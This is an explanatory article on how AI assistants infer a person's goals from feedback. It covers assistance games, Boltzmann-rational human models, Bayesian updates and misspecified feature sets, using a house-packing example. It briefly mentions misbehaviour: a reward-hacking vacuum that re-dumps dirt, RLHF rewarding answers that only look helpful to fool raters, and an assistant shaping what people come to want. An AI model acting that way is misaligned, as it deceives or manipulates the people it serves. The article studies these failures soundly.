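# Learning a person's goals while working with them: how AI assistants infer values from feedback, and how the process fails

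## Helping a person whose goals the assistant does not know

Value alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to act in line with what people want and value. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reviewed 172 papers on the subject and found that definitions varied and were often shallow, and that some papers gave none. They define value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines.

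In the simplest case, a person and an assistant work together on one task. The assistant, which may be a robot, a program, or a language model, is there to help but starts out unsure of the person's goals. It can observe what the person does and says, and which of its own actions the person leaves alone or undoes. While the task is under way, it has to work out from this evidence what would help.

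A person and an AI assistant are packing boxes before a house move, and the person has said "pack the kitchen". The assistant puts a plate in a box without paper, and the person takes it out and wraps it. The assistant can't tell from the instruction whether that plate is special or the person wants everything wrapped, even if the packing then runs past midnight.

People have long distrusted the seemingly obvious remedy of giving a better instruction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) opens with the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". It also uses a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that receives a reward for each bit of dirt it cleans up. The robot's best strategy is to keep dumping the dirt on the floor and cleaning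 it up again forever.

Today's language models read instructions far more sensibly than that, but they still trip over what the instructions leave out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, built 100 tests from real software jobs on the freelance platform Upwork, each of which had paid at least 4,000 US dollars. In every one the client's opening request omitted things the software needed. A coding agent could question a simulated client until it felt ready, and then had to build the software alone. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed all the acceptance tests on 67 of the 100 jobs, and the weakest on 39. Some of those failures are failures of building: when Li and colleagues quizzed GPT-6 Astra on what the client wanted, it scored 87.5%. (They also chose jobs with incomplete requests on purpose, so the result measures how hard such gaps are to close and gives no rate at which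 clients leave them.)

The damage depends on which part of the instructions is vague or missing. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 48 computer tasks so that the goal, the context or the constraints (rules such as which files the agent may open) were vague or missing. They ran five models in four software setups, for a total of 20,160 runs. Unclear goals cut the share of completed tasks by 57.2 percentage points, though that includes runs in which the agent stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2.1 points, but compliance with those constraints fell by 73 points. The second result is more worrying for anyone who relies on written instructions, because the agent finishes the task and the output looks fine, but the agent has broken a rule that the person cared about and did not think to mention.

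### Goals, beliefs and a model of the person

An assistant that reasons about unstated goals needs a way to write goals down. The usual device is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions by how well they serve the person's goals. It works on features, the measurable aspects of an outcome. For a plate, two features will do, speed and care. A plate that goes into the box unwrapped has features $\phi = (1, 0)$, all speed and no care, and a wrapped plate has $(0, 1)$. The reward function weighs the features and adds them up:

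$$R(x; w) = w_{\text{speed}}\,\phi_{\text{speed}}(x) + w_{\text{care}}\,\phi_{\text{care}}(x)$$

The weights $w$ are the reward parameters, the unknown numbers that determine this person's reward function. Reward parameters need not be weights, so researchers use $\theta$ for them in general. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in a coding task, the parameters could be a set of test cases that the finished program should pass.

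The assistant doesn't know the true weights, so it has a belief, which assigns a probability to each set of weights it considers possible. Suppose it considers two sets, (0.8, 0.2) for a "speed first" person and (0.2, 0.8) for a "care first" person. Most people moving house are in a hurry, so the assistant starts with a probability of 0.7 on speed first and 0.3 on care first. These starting probabilities are its prior.

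To learn anything from a wrapped plate, the assistant also needs a human model, an assumption about how the person's goals produce their actions. Somebody who wraps a plate may value it or may wrap things out of habit whatever the goal. The behaviour looks the same either way, so more observation can't replace the assumption. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, a retrospective by a researcher who worked on a follow-up to the 2016 paper, describes how early work assumed that people always choose the best option. That assumption was untenable because people make mistakes and because the true goal is usually missing from the list of goals under consideration.

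The standard replacement is Boltzmann rationality: people choose better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. In the notation of Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, slightly simplified, a person with weights $w$ who faces a set of options $C$ picks option $c$ with probability

$$P(c \mid w) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, R(c; w))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, R(c'; w))}$$

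The number $\beta$ (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the better option. As beta approaches zero, the person chooses at random, and as it grows without limit, the person chooses the best option, or picks with equal probability among those tied for best (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*).

Jeon and colleagues offer one derivation of the exponential in the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the assistant knows only that the person's choices come, on average, within some margin of the best available reward. The maximum-entropy distribution, which assumes nothing beyond this, has exactly the Boltzmann form, and a wider margin means a smaller beta. The formula describes somebody who knows what they like but falls short of the best option. To describe somebody who is still finding out what they like, *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) has to add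 the assumption that the person's own estimate of the reward approaches the true reward over time.

Bayes' rule then runs the human model backwards, from the choice to the goal:

$$P(w \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid w)\,P(w)}{\sum_{w'} P(c \mid w')\,P(w')}$$

The new belief in a set of weights is the old belief times the probability that a person with those weights would have made this choice, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

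### What one wrapped plate is worth

The assistant packs the first plate unwrapped. On its prior that was reasonable: the average of the two sets of weights, each counted by its probability, is 0.62 for speed and 0.38 for care. The person now has two options, to leave the plate as it is or to wrap it, and wraps it. Take beta to be 2. A speed-first person would do this with probability

$$\frac{e^{2 \times 0.2}}{e^{2 \times 0.2} + e^{2 \times 0.8}} = \frac{1.49}{1.49 + 4.95} = 0.23$$

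and a care-first person with probability 0.77. Bayes' rule gives the rest.

| | Reward, plate left unwrapped | Reward, plate wrapped | Probability of wrapping | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed first | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| Care first | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The average weights are now 0.45 for speed and 0.55 for care, so the assistant wraps the next plate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting on the average is the best an assistant can do once it will learn nothing further. Suppose a second unwrapped plate was already in the box, and the person takes it out and wraps it too. The same calculation then raises the assistant's belief that the person puts care first from 0.59 to 0.83.

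Each correction multiplies the odds that the person puts care first by $e^{0.6\beta}$, where 0.6 is the difference in reward between the two ways of packing. At beta 2 the factor is 3.3. At beta 10 it is about 400, and a single wrapped plate raises the assistant's belief from 0.3 to 0.99. At beta 0 the factor is 1, so the assistant learns nothing however many plates the person wraps. The correction is the same in all three cases, and only the assumption about the person differs. If the person wrapped that one plate because it was their grandmother's, the assistant with beta 10 is now almost certain, wrongly, that they put care first.

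### From a hidden goal to a shared game

The assistant must also decide how to act on its belief about the person's goal. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues treated this as a planning problem in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (2014). They started from the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of decisions over time, which consists of states of the world, actions that move the world from one state to another with certain probabilities, and a reward at each step. Their model is the hidden-goal MDP, a name from Fern and Tadepalli's earlier *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. The person begins with one goal from a finite list, and the assistant sees every state and action but never the goal. This makes the model a special case of the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem in which part of the situation is hidden.

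Fern and colleagues tried this on 12 computer science graduate students in two small games. In one, the student crossed a grid to fetch wood, food or gold and had to open a door at each step, while the assistant tried to open the right door first. The assistant saved a little over half of the actions an ideal player would need alone. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the other game, which involved cooking eight recipes, the better of two planning shortcuts saved 64%. The lists of goals were short and the students were few, but the gap between 25% and the assistant's result is a fair measure of how much inferring the goal helped.

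The person in this model is part of the environment, a fixed rule that maps states and goals to actions, so only the assistant adapts. Fern and colleagues proved that even with this simplification, finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a fast general method. Their proof relies on a person whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until the end, and they call such cases pathological.

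Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the person a player. They named the result cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), and most later work calls it an assistance game. Its parts are these:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the packing example |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ | states of the world | where each plate is, and whether it has paper round it |
| $A^H$, $A^R$ | the actions open to the person and to the assistant | wrap, leave, pack, fetch a box |
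| $T$ | the probability of each next state, given the present state and both actions | a plate usually stays where somebody puts it |
| $\Theta$ | the possible reward parameters, of which only the person sees the true one | speed first, care first |
| $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ | the one reward function that both partners share | speed and care, weighed by the person's weights |
| $P_0$ | the starting probabilities of states and parameters, which both partners know | 0.7 and 0.3 |
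| $\gamma$ | a discount factor between 0 and 1 | how much plates packed later count |

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and $\theta$. At each step, both partners see the state, act, and then see each other's action. The assistant can base its choices on every state and action so far, but not on the rewards, which would reveal $\theta$. The aim is to find a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one for each partner, that together maximize the expected sum of discounted rewards.

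The person and the assistant share a reward in this game, so nobody has to add teaching or learning as a separate objective. The person has a reason to teach because they gain when the assistant understands their goals, and the assistant has a reason to learn because it gains only through the person's true reward.

The game assumes that a fixed $\theta$ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) challenges this assumption with an argument from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values have no common measure. If he was right, a person may have no single true utility function, and an assistant that considers many candidates would still not find a correct one. A fixed trade-off seems a harmless simplification for plates and paper, but it is a worse one when an assistant helps somebody choose between a career and a family.

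### Two results from 2016

General algorithms for cooperative games in which the two partners hold different information take doubly exponential time, because each partner may have to reason about everything the other has seen. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that an assistance game is easier to solve because it reduces to an ordinary POMDP with a single decision-maker.

The reduction uses an imaginary coordinator who sees whatever both partners can see. Before each move, the coordinator gives the assistant an action and gives the person a rulebook, such as "if you put speed first, leave the plate; if you put care first, wrap it." The person follows the line for their own case. Since $\theta$ is the only thing the person knows and the assistant does not, the rulebook needs one line for each possible $\theta$, and the coordinator's problem has only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ hidden states.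 In the packing example, that is twice the number of possible plate arrangements.

Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. The history of which plate the person wrapped, and when, affects these policies only through that belief, which is 0.59 here.

This makes the problem easier, but it is still hard because the number of possible rulebooks grows so quickly. Two actions and two kinds of person give four, while ten actions and twenty kinds of person give $10^{20}$. The reduction also lets the partners agree on a joint strategy before the person learns $\theta$, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a real person to follow one. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the assistant also sees its score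 after each round. It gives the first efficient methods with a guarantee, which is that the partners' reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best joint strategy would have earned. It also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

In the second result of 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person working in front of an assistant that is learning should not always do the task as well as possible, as if alone. Much work on robot learning had assumed an expert demonstrator who does that. The researchers' example is small enough to check by hand.

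A person wants paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1 - \theta$, and the assistant begins with every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items in any mix. Then the assistant, working alone, makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. An expert makes two staples, the most valuable mix, worth 1.02. The assistant infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5, acts on the average of that range, 0.25, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. The total is 46.92. If the person makes one of each instead, the items are worth 1.00, and the assistant concludes that the two kinds are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The total is 51. The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains more than 4 overall. Making one of each gives the higher total whenever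 $\theta$ lies between 41/92 and 51/92, roughly 0.45 to 0.55, but the expert would make that choice only at exactly 0.5.

A simulation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues supports the same conclusion. A demonstrator moved across a grid with areas of high and low reward while an assistant watched and inferred the reward function. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator visited both good areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the assistant did better on every measure when it watched the teaching demonstrator. Both demonstrators were programs, so the experiment shows what a person could gain by teaching, but not whether people do teach this way or what happens when an assistant wrongly assumes they do. A follow-up varied how close to optimal the assistant expected the demonstrator to be, which beta controls in the packing example.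 An intermediate value worked best. With a very low value, the assistant learned nothing from the demonstration, and with a very high one, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

### Recordings and ratings

CIRL takes its name from an older approach, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). An IRL algorithm takes recordings of behaviour and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal or nearly optimal. According to *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, some people in the mid-2010s imagined a plan for aligning AI with IRL that they already knew was naive. They would run IRL over a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, to extract human values, and then train a system to maximise those values.

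Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name two flaws in plain IRL. The first is that a robot that copies the reward function of somebody who wants coffee in the morning ends up wanting coffee itself, when it should want the person to have some. This is easy to fix. The second flaw is more serious. Somebody doing a task efficiently does not stop to point out where the spare supplies are, so a recording of them contains no teaching. The assistant also cannot ask a recording questions. And a video of a person packing alone never shows how they react when somebody else puts an unwrapped plate in the box, which was the only thing the assistant in the packing example learned from.

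Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that shaped the first popular chatbots, relies on asking people directly which answers they prefer. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score highly on the reward model. The people giving feedback judge answers but don't work on the task themselves, as the person in an assistance game does.

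Laidlaw and colleagues argue that that difference causes two problems. The first is that a judge can be fooled, so training rewards answers that look helpful even if they aren't. The second is that each score applies to a single answer, so a model gains little by admitting that it is unsure or asking what the person meant. An assistance game, they argue, removes the incentive to deceive because the assistant's payoff depends on the person's true reward and not on a rating. This holds in the mathematics, but an assistant in use still learns about the true reward only through what the person does and its model of human behavior, so the protection depends on how accurate that model is.

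By 2022, according to the retrospective, RLHF had nevertheless become the default. Developers trained a reward model on preferences and optimised against it, with no person acting alongside the AI. The retrospective gives two reasons for the neglect of assistance games: they were too hard to apply to large models, and they were not very fruitful even as theory. The 2026 theorems are some evidence against the second reason. The best counterexample to the first so far comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained an assistant to help people build houses in a version of the video game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible house designs.

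## Choosing what the assistant can believe the person wants

The packing assistant could move from "speed first" to "care first" because both goals were on its list from the start. Bayes' rule only shifts probability among the goals on the list, so a missing goal stays at probability zero however many plates the person wraps. Whoever builds the assistant therefore decides, before anyone uses it, which goals it can learn.

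A short list of goals is the simplest choice, and it was enough for the recipes in Fern and colleagues' kitchen game. For more freedom, a builder can fix the features, such as speed and care, and let the assistant learn their weights, which covers every trade-off between them. A neural network can instead compute the reward from raw measurements, such as the position of every joint of a robot arm, so that nobody has to name any features. The goal can also be a description in words, which a language model applies to each new case.

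| Set of possible goals | Feedback it needs | What a person can check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list | a few actions or corrections | every goal, by name | the true goal is not on the list |
| Weights on known features | a few corrections or demonstrations | the weights, if the features make sense | a feature is missing |
| Neural network | many varied demonstrations | very little | it fits the examples for the wrong reason |
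| Description in words | a short conversation | the text, though not how the model will apply it | the model takes the words differently from the person |

The neural network needs so much feedback because it can explain the same behaviour in many ways. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who shows a robot arm how to carry a cup around a laptop. The demonstration fits equally well whether the person wants to protect the laptop or likes curved paths. In their experiments, a network that learned from up to ten expert demonstrations did not improve steadily as it received more, and its accuracy depended heavily on which ones it received. More data might have fixed this, as they acknowledge, but a person would have had to provide it.

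### Two plates that do not fit

An assistant needs far less feedback when it already knows the features, as long as they include what the person cares about. Suppose the person wants the breakfast plates within reach tomorrow morning and everything else safe. The assistant packs two plates unwrapped. The person wraps the first, a serving plate, and leaves the second, a breakfast plate, unwrapped. The assistant has no feature for reach, so it treats the first choice as evidence for care and the second as evidence for speed. With beta at 2, a speed-first person makes this pair of choices with probability 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18. A care-first person makes it with probability 0.77 × 0.23, which is the same, so after both choices the assistant's belief is back at 0.7 and 0.3.

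The pair does carry information about beta. Somebody choosing at random, with beta at 0, would produce it with probability 0.25, compared with 0.18 at beta 2 and about 0.002 at beta 10 under either goal. An assistant that starts out considering beta 0 and beta 2 equally likely should give beta 0 a probability of 0.58 after one such pair and 0.85 after five. If the person had wrapped all ten plates, it would have given beta 2 a probability of 0.96. A falling estimate of beta is therefore a warning that the person is choosing either at random or by something outside the set, in which case researchers call the set misspecified.

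The problem here is the set of goals the assistant can consider. Suppose it has a third feature, reach, which is 1 for a breakfast plate left bare and 0 otherwise. Weights of 0 for speed, 0.37 for care and 0.74 for reach then explain both choices, and the joint probability of those choices at beta 2 rises to 0.46.

A correction can leave a robot arm behaving worse than before. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, by Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), opens with an example in which a person pushes a robot arm carrying a cup away from their body. The robot has no feature for distance from people, but it does have one for the cup's distance from the table, which the push also changes. It infers that the person wants the cup closer to the table and carries it lower from then on.

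Their remedy is to check how much effort the person wasted. Somebody who wanted the cup lower would push straight down. For each push $u$, the robot works out how its known features changed and finds the gentlest push $u^*$ that would have changed them equally. It then estimates

$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\left(\lVert u\rVert^2 - \lVert u^*\rVert^2\right)}$$

where $k$ is the number of dimensions of the push. A push that wastes a lot of effort gives a low estimate, which suggests that the person was after something else. The robot converts the estimate into a probability that the correction concerned a feature it knows, and shrinks its update in proportion. To calibrate the conversion, the researchers recorded 12 people making corrections whose purpose they had assigned.

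Twelve participants then corrected a robot that carried a cup badly. In half of the tasks, the robot lacked the feature that the participants were correcting. In those tasks, the cautious method ended significantly closer to the behaviour they wanted than a method that treated every push as reliable evidence of their goals. When the robot had the feature, caution did not measurably worsen the results. Participants noticed less unintended learning with the cautious robot, but they did not rate it as significantly better at the task or at understanding them. That makes sense, since caution keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but doesn't teach it what the person wants.

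### When the warning is wrong

An estimate of beta is meaningful only if the weight vector has a fixed length, because doubling every weight and halving beta leaves the predictions unchanged. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) therefore fix the length at one and keep a joint belief over weights and beta in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. The reach weights above match the old ones in length for the same reason. If every weight vector the assistant considers is plausible only at a low beta, the range it considers probably leaves out something the person wants.

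Twelve people demonstrated how to carry a cup past a laptop. When the robot had a feature for distance from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave it high confidence in the correct weights. When people instead kept the cup away from their own bodies, a distance the robot had no feature for, its confidence was consistently low.

Two further cases went less well. From a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot became confident that avoiding the laptop was the goal. The robot does not detect this kind of error, because the wrong goal explains the behaviour well. The opposite error appeared when people tried to keep the cup close to the table. By the robot's measure, the best path drops to table height at once and stays there, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so single demonstrations looked noisy even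 though the feature was in the set. Pooling all 12 demonstrations fixed this.

Adding features doesn't fully solve the problem either. Bobu and colleagues point out that a richer set of features can explain almost any single input, so a missing feature looks like slight noise until the person has given a lot more feedback. They suggest that when confidence is low, a robot sharing a task should stop and ask, while one working alone near a person may ignore the correction. Ignoring it seems a poor choice for the packing assistant, since the person would have to keep taking plates out of boxes.

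### Teaching the missing feature

If the assistant does stop, the person needs a way to supply what is missing. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper, introduced feature traces for this purpose, and the 2022 work extends them. When the estimate of beta falls below a threshold, the robot asks for a trace. The person moves the arm from where the feature is strongest, say with the cup right above the laptop, to where the feature no longer matters, and doesn't have to assign any numbers. Each position on the path should score at least as high on the feature as every later one, so a path of 31 positions, the average in these experiments, gives 465 pairs to learn from.

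A small neural network then learns a feature $\phi$ that reproduces the ordering. The probability that position $s$ scores higher than position $s'$ has the Boltzmann form again, this time with two positions in place of two actions:

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)} + e^{\phi(s')}}$$

Once the network has learned the feature, the robot adds it to the set and updates the weights as usual, using the push it could not explain before. Four traces from an expert were enough to teach simple features, such as height above the table.

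Bobu and colleagues also had 12 people unfamiliar with the method teach features in a simulator, using ten traces for each feature. When the robot lacked a single feature, their teaching led to a more accurate reward function than the neural network learned from expert demonstrations on the real arm. The advantage disappeared when the robot had to build its whole reward function from features novices had taught, presumably because the errors in several rough features added up. The researchers also told participants which feature to teach, so the study did not test whether someone annoyed with a robot could identify the feature behind the annoyance. For something as abstract as comfort, they might not know where to start a trace.

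Some preferences have little to do with how a robot's arm moves. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) lets the person rearrange the scene instead, which suits preferences about objects and how they relate to each other. For example, to show which plates should be easiest to reach, the person could line them up from the ones they need at breakfast to the ones they won't need for a month.

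### Getting the feature from a sentence

Most people would rather say "I need those for breakfast" than define a feature. A language model can turn a remark like this into a feature, but it tends to produce too many. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) compared its method, ALGAE, with prompting a model for features or a reward. The prompted models did better than chance but included many irrelevant features in their reward functions. ALGAE adds missing features one after another and never removes any.

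*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes a successor, FLEX, that can also broaden features and drop them. If somebody says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX first adds distance from the laptop as a feature, and the language model writes the code to measure it. FLEX then widens the feature to cover all electronics and drops an irrelevant one about a wooden bowl. Demonstrations are used afterwards to set the weights, which is sensible because a sentence can easily name what matters but is a poor way to specify how much it matters.

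On seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, where 1 is the best possible path and 0 the worst. ALGAE scored 1.00 when the only fault was a missing feature and 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden an existing one. A single prompt asking the model for the whole new feature set scored from 0.64 to 0.99. The researchers designed the problems around FLEX's three operations, so some advantage was to be expected. A test with a sequence of five corrections to a simulated robot arm is more informative. The rival methods got worse as they collected spurious features, and FLEX did not. Twelve participants who typed their own corrections also rated FLEX significantly better than two rivals at understanding their intent.

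Those participants were conveying preferences that the researchers had chosen, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, and almost anyone would guess these. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense, and its developers say it fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. The experiments used GPT-4o, which is far behind the models of late 2026, and a better model would surely guess more. But it could not use common sense to work out which plate came from somebody's grandmother. FLEX also does not use what a remark such as "stay even further away" implies about weights. *QuickLAP* (2025) addresses that problem by interpreting a physical correction and a spoken explanation together.

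The robot can also have too little evidence about a feature that is already in the set. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) finds such features by comparing demonstrations. People keep a feature steady when they are attending to it, so a feature that varies widely may be one they neglected to show. The robot names that feature in plain language and asks for demonstrations that address it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses the same signal to choose which pairs of behaviours to ask a person to compare. Both methods can greatly reduce the feedback needed, but the second explicitly assumes that the robot already has a set of candidate features.

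### Working out what a value means

Speed and reach are easy to put into words once somebody thinks of them, but "respect" or "fairness" can mean different things to everyone who uses the word. McKinlay and colleagues note that guidelines for AI too often describe values in unspecific language, which leaves developers to interpret them. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, hand the interpretation to the person. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, works through a chat:

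1. The person names a value, such as respect. The system groups more than 1,000 recordings of an agent's behaviour by similarity and shows one from each group. The person explains in a few sentences whether the agent acted respectfully.
2. A language model guesses which features the person is judging by and suggests others to consider. The person confirms, rejects or rethinks, and may go back and judge the recordings again.
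3. The system looks for recordings on which its own verdict is closest to a coin toss and asks the person to explain those.
4. Everything the person wrote goes into a prompt, and a language model with that prompt acts as the reward function. It reads a new recording and returns 1 or 0.

In the first study, 21 people judged an agent that picked apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with its own owner. Together, they based their judgments on 12 features. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while others considered whether it picked up litter before eating, or whether a neighbour had trespassed first. Only one pair of participants used the same features. A single neural network trained on 630 of their labels, 30 from each person, did no better than chance, which is strong evidence that the differences between people were more than noise.

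After a conversation of about 16 minutes, the system predicted a person's own labels with 68% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A version that used only the explanations from before the reflective part reached 59%. The gain may come partly from having more text. Even at 68%, the system got many labels wrong, and nobody trained an agent on the result.

In the second study, nine people judged what a self-driving car should do when it cannot avoid killing somebody. The system reached 65%, but ordinary neural networks, each trained on 30 labels from one person, averaged 79%. Those networks were given a short list of numbers describing each dilemma, so somebody had already chosen the features. The participants also agreed with one another more than in the first study. Conversation helps most when people disagree about which features matter and nobody has written them down.

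### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods try to represent the person's preferences better. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking of outcomes omits the reasons. A reward function also assumes that the person can place everything on one scale, the assumption that worried Isaiah Berlin. If it scores each moment separately, it can't express a preference about the order of events, such as litter before apples. Preferences also change with time and context, so it is unclear which ones an assistant should match. The researchers propose that AI systems should instead meet the normative standards of their social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake should agree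 on these standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject reward learning only beyond narrow tasks and contexts in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Their objection therefore doesn't apply to packing a kitchen, where people are willing to weigh ten minutes against the risk of a chipped plate. Several of their alternatives would also keep the inference but use richer sets of possible goals, including reward functions that cover sequences of events and utilities that leave some options unranked. The standard of a good assistant doesn't replace the inference either, because a good assistant would still have to find out which plates the person needs in the morning.

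This reply works for the packing assistant, but it is much weaker for a general-purpose language model, which may help someone pack boxes in one conversation and decide whether to leave a marriage in the next. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) extends the objection by arguing that interaction partly creates preferences, so an assistant judged only by whether it satisfies them could succeed by shaping what people come to want. There is a mild case in the apple study, where several participants told Blair and colleagues that the system's suggestions had led them to revise what they meant by respect, so part of the definition it learned from them had started as its own suggestion.

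## Learning from corrections, approvals, words and the person's own work

So far, the packing assistant has learned only from a person taking a plate out of a box and wrapping it. People also press buttons, say "careful with those", stop the assistant halfway, or ignore it and keep packing their own boxes. Jeon and colleagues showed that the Boltzmann formula can model many of these signals. The assistant treats each signal as a choice from a set of options and estimates which goals would make that choice likely.

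For every kind of signal, the assistant needs to know the set of options $C$ that the person was choosing from. It also needs a grounding $\psi$, a rule that translates each option into behaviour. For example, a reward function can't score a shout until the grounding translates it into a way of putting plates in boxes. The Boltzmann formula then works for every signal, with $R(\psi(c); w)$ in place of $R(c; w)$.

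Suppose the person shouts "stop" while a bare plate is on its way to the box, instead of letting the assistant carry on. Shouting leaves the plate on the counter, which is worth 0 because it involves neither speed nor care. Carrying on is worth 0.8 to a speed-first person and 0.2 to a care-first person. At beta 2, a speed-first person would shout with probability 0.17 and a care-first person with probability 0.40, so the assistant's belief in care first rises from 0.30 to 0.51. That belief rose to 0.59 when the person wrapped the plate themselves. The shout is weaker evidence because the assistant learns what the person objected to but not what they would have preferred.

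| Signal | Options | Behaviour the assistant scores | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | the two behaviours on offer | the behaviour itself | anything the two have in common |
| Demonstration | every way of doing the task | the behaviour itself | which of several goals with the same best behaviour is the right one |
| Physical correction | every push the person could have given | the planned path, bent to fit the push | anything a push cannot change, such as where the path ends |
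| Stop | stop it, or let it carry on | the work so far and then nothing, or the whole plan | what the person would have preferred |
| Approval or disapproval | the two buttons | what the assistant did, or what the person expected | what the person expected |
| Words | everything the person might have said | the average over all behaviours that fit the words | differences among behaviours that fit equally well |
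| Edit | the draft, or the edited version | the text itself | whether the untouched parts are good or only tolerable |
| State of the room | every state the room could be in | the past actions that could have produced it | which of those actions took place |

The last row covers evidence that people leave unintentionally. If a carpet shows no footprints, people have probably been walking around it, and a robot should do the same. The packing assistant could learn the same way from a box the person filled the night before.

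Only comparisons and buttons come with a visible set of options. For other signals, the assistant has to guess what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can worsen its estimate of the reward. They also point out that the person chooses which kind of signal to give. Somebody who hits the off switch has chosen not to correct the assistant or explain, and the assistant misses that information if it considers only the stop.

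### What a push does to the weights

Under the standard controller, a robot arm gives way when a person pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) argue in *Physical Interaction as Communication* that people usually push a robot because it is doing the task wrong, so the robot should also change the rest of its plan.

Their robot first works out what path the person had in mind. It takes its own planned path $\xi_r$ and bends it in the direction of the push, keeping both ends fixed and letting the change fade out smoothly along the way. The robot assumes that the bent path $\xi_h$ scores well on the person's reward function and stays close to the original:

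$$P(\xi_h \mid \xi_r; w) \propto \exp\left(R(\xi_h; w) - \lambda \lVert \xi_h - \xi_r \rVert^2\right)$$

The term with $\lambda$ stands for effort, since people don't push harder than they need to. To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to add up the scores of every possible path, which takes too long while somebody is holding its arm. Losey and colleagues approximate the sum, which leaves only the difference in reward between the two paths. They also assume that the true weights lie near the robot's first guess $w_0$, with a variance of $\alpha$. The most probable weights after one push are then those that maximise

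$$w \cdot \left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right) - \frac{1}{2\alpha}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

where $\Phi$ adds up the features along a path. Setting the derivative to zero gives the update, which the robot repeats at each push:

$$\hat w_{\text{new}} = \hat w_{\text{old}} + \alpha\left(\Phi(\xi_h) - \Phi(\xi_r)\right)$$

If the person's path has more of some feature than the robot's, the weight of that feature goes up. The packing assistant can use the same rule, starting from its average weights of 0.62 for speed and 0.38 for care. Swapping a bare plate for a wrapped one changes speed and care by $(-1, +1)$, so with $\alpha$ at 0.1 the weights move to 0.52 and 0.48 after one correction and to 0.42 and 0.58 after two. The full calculation with Bayes' rule put care ahead after one correction, but it had only two goals to consider. The weight update handles any number of features in a fraction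 of a second, but it keeps a single best guess and doesn't track how uncertain that guess is.

Ten people tried the method on a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or took it over a laptop. They used significantly less force and spent less time in contact with the learning robot than with the standard one, and its paths were closer to those the researchers had asked for. Participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 1.7 for the standard robot. They did not find it more predictable, and one remarked that after a hard push it would seem to "fall into another mode".

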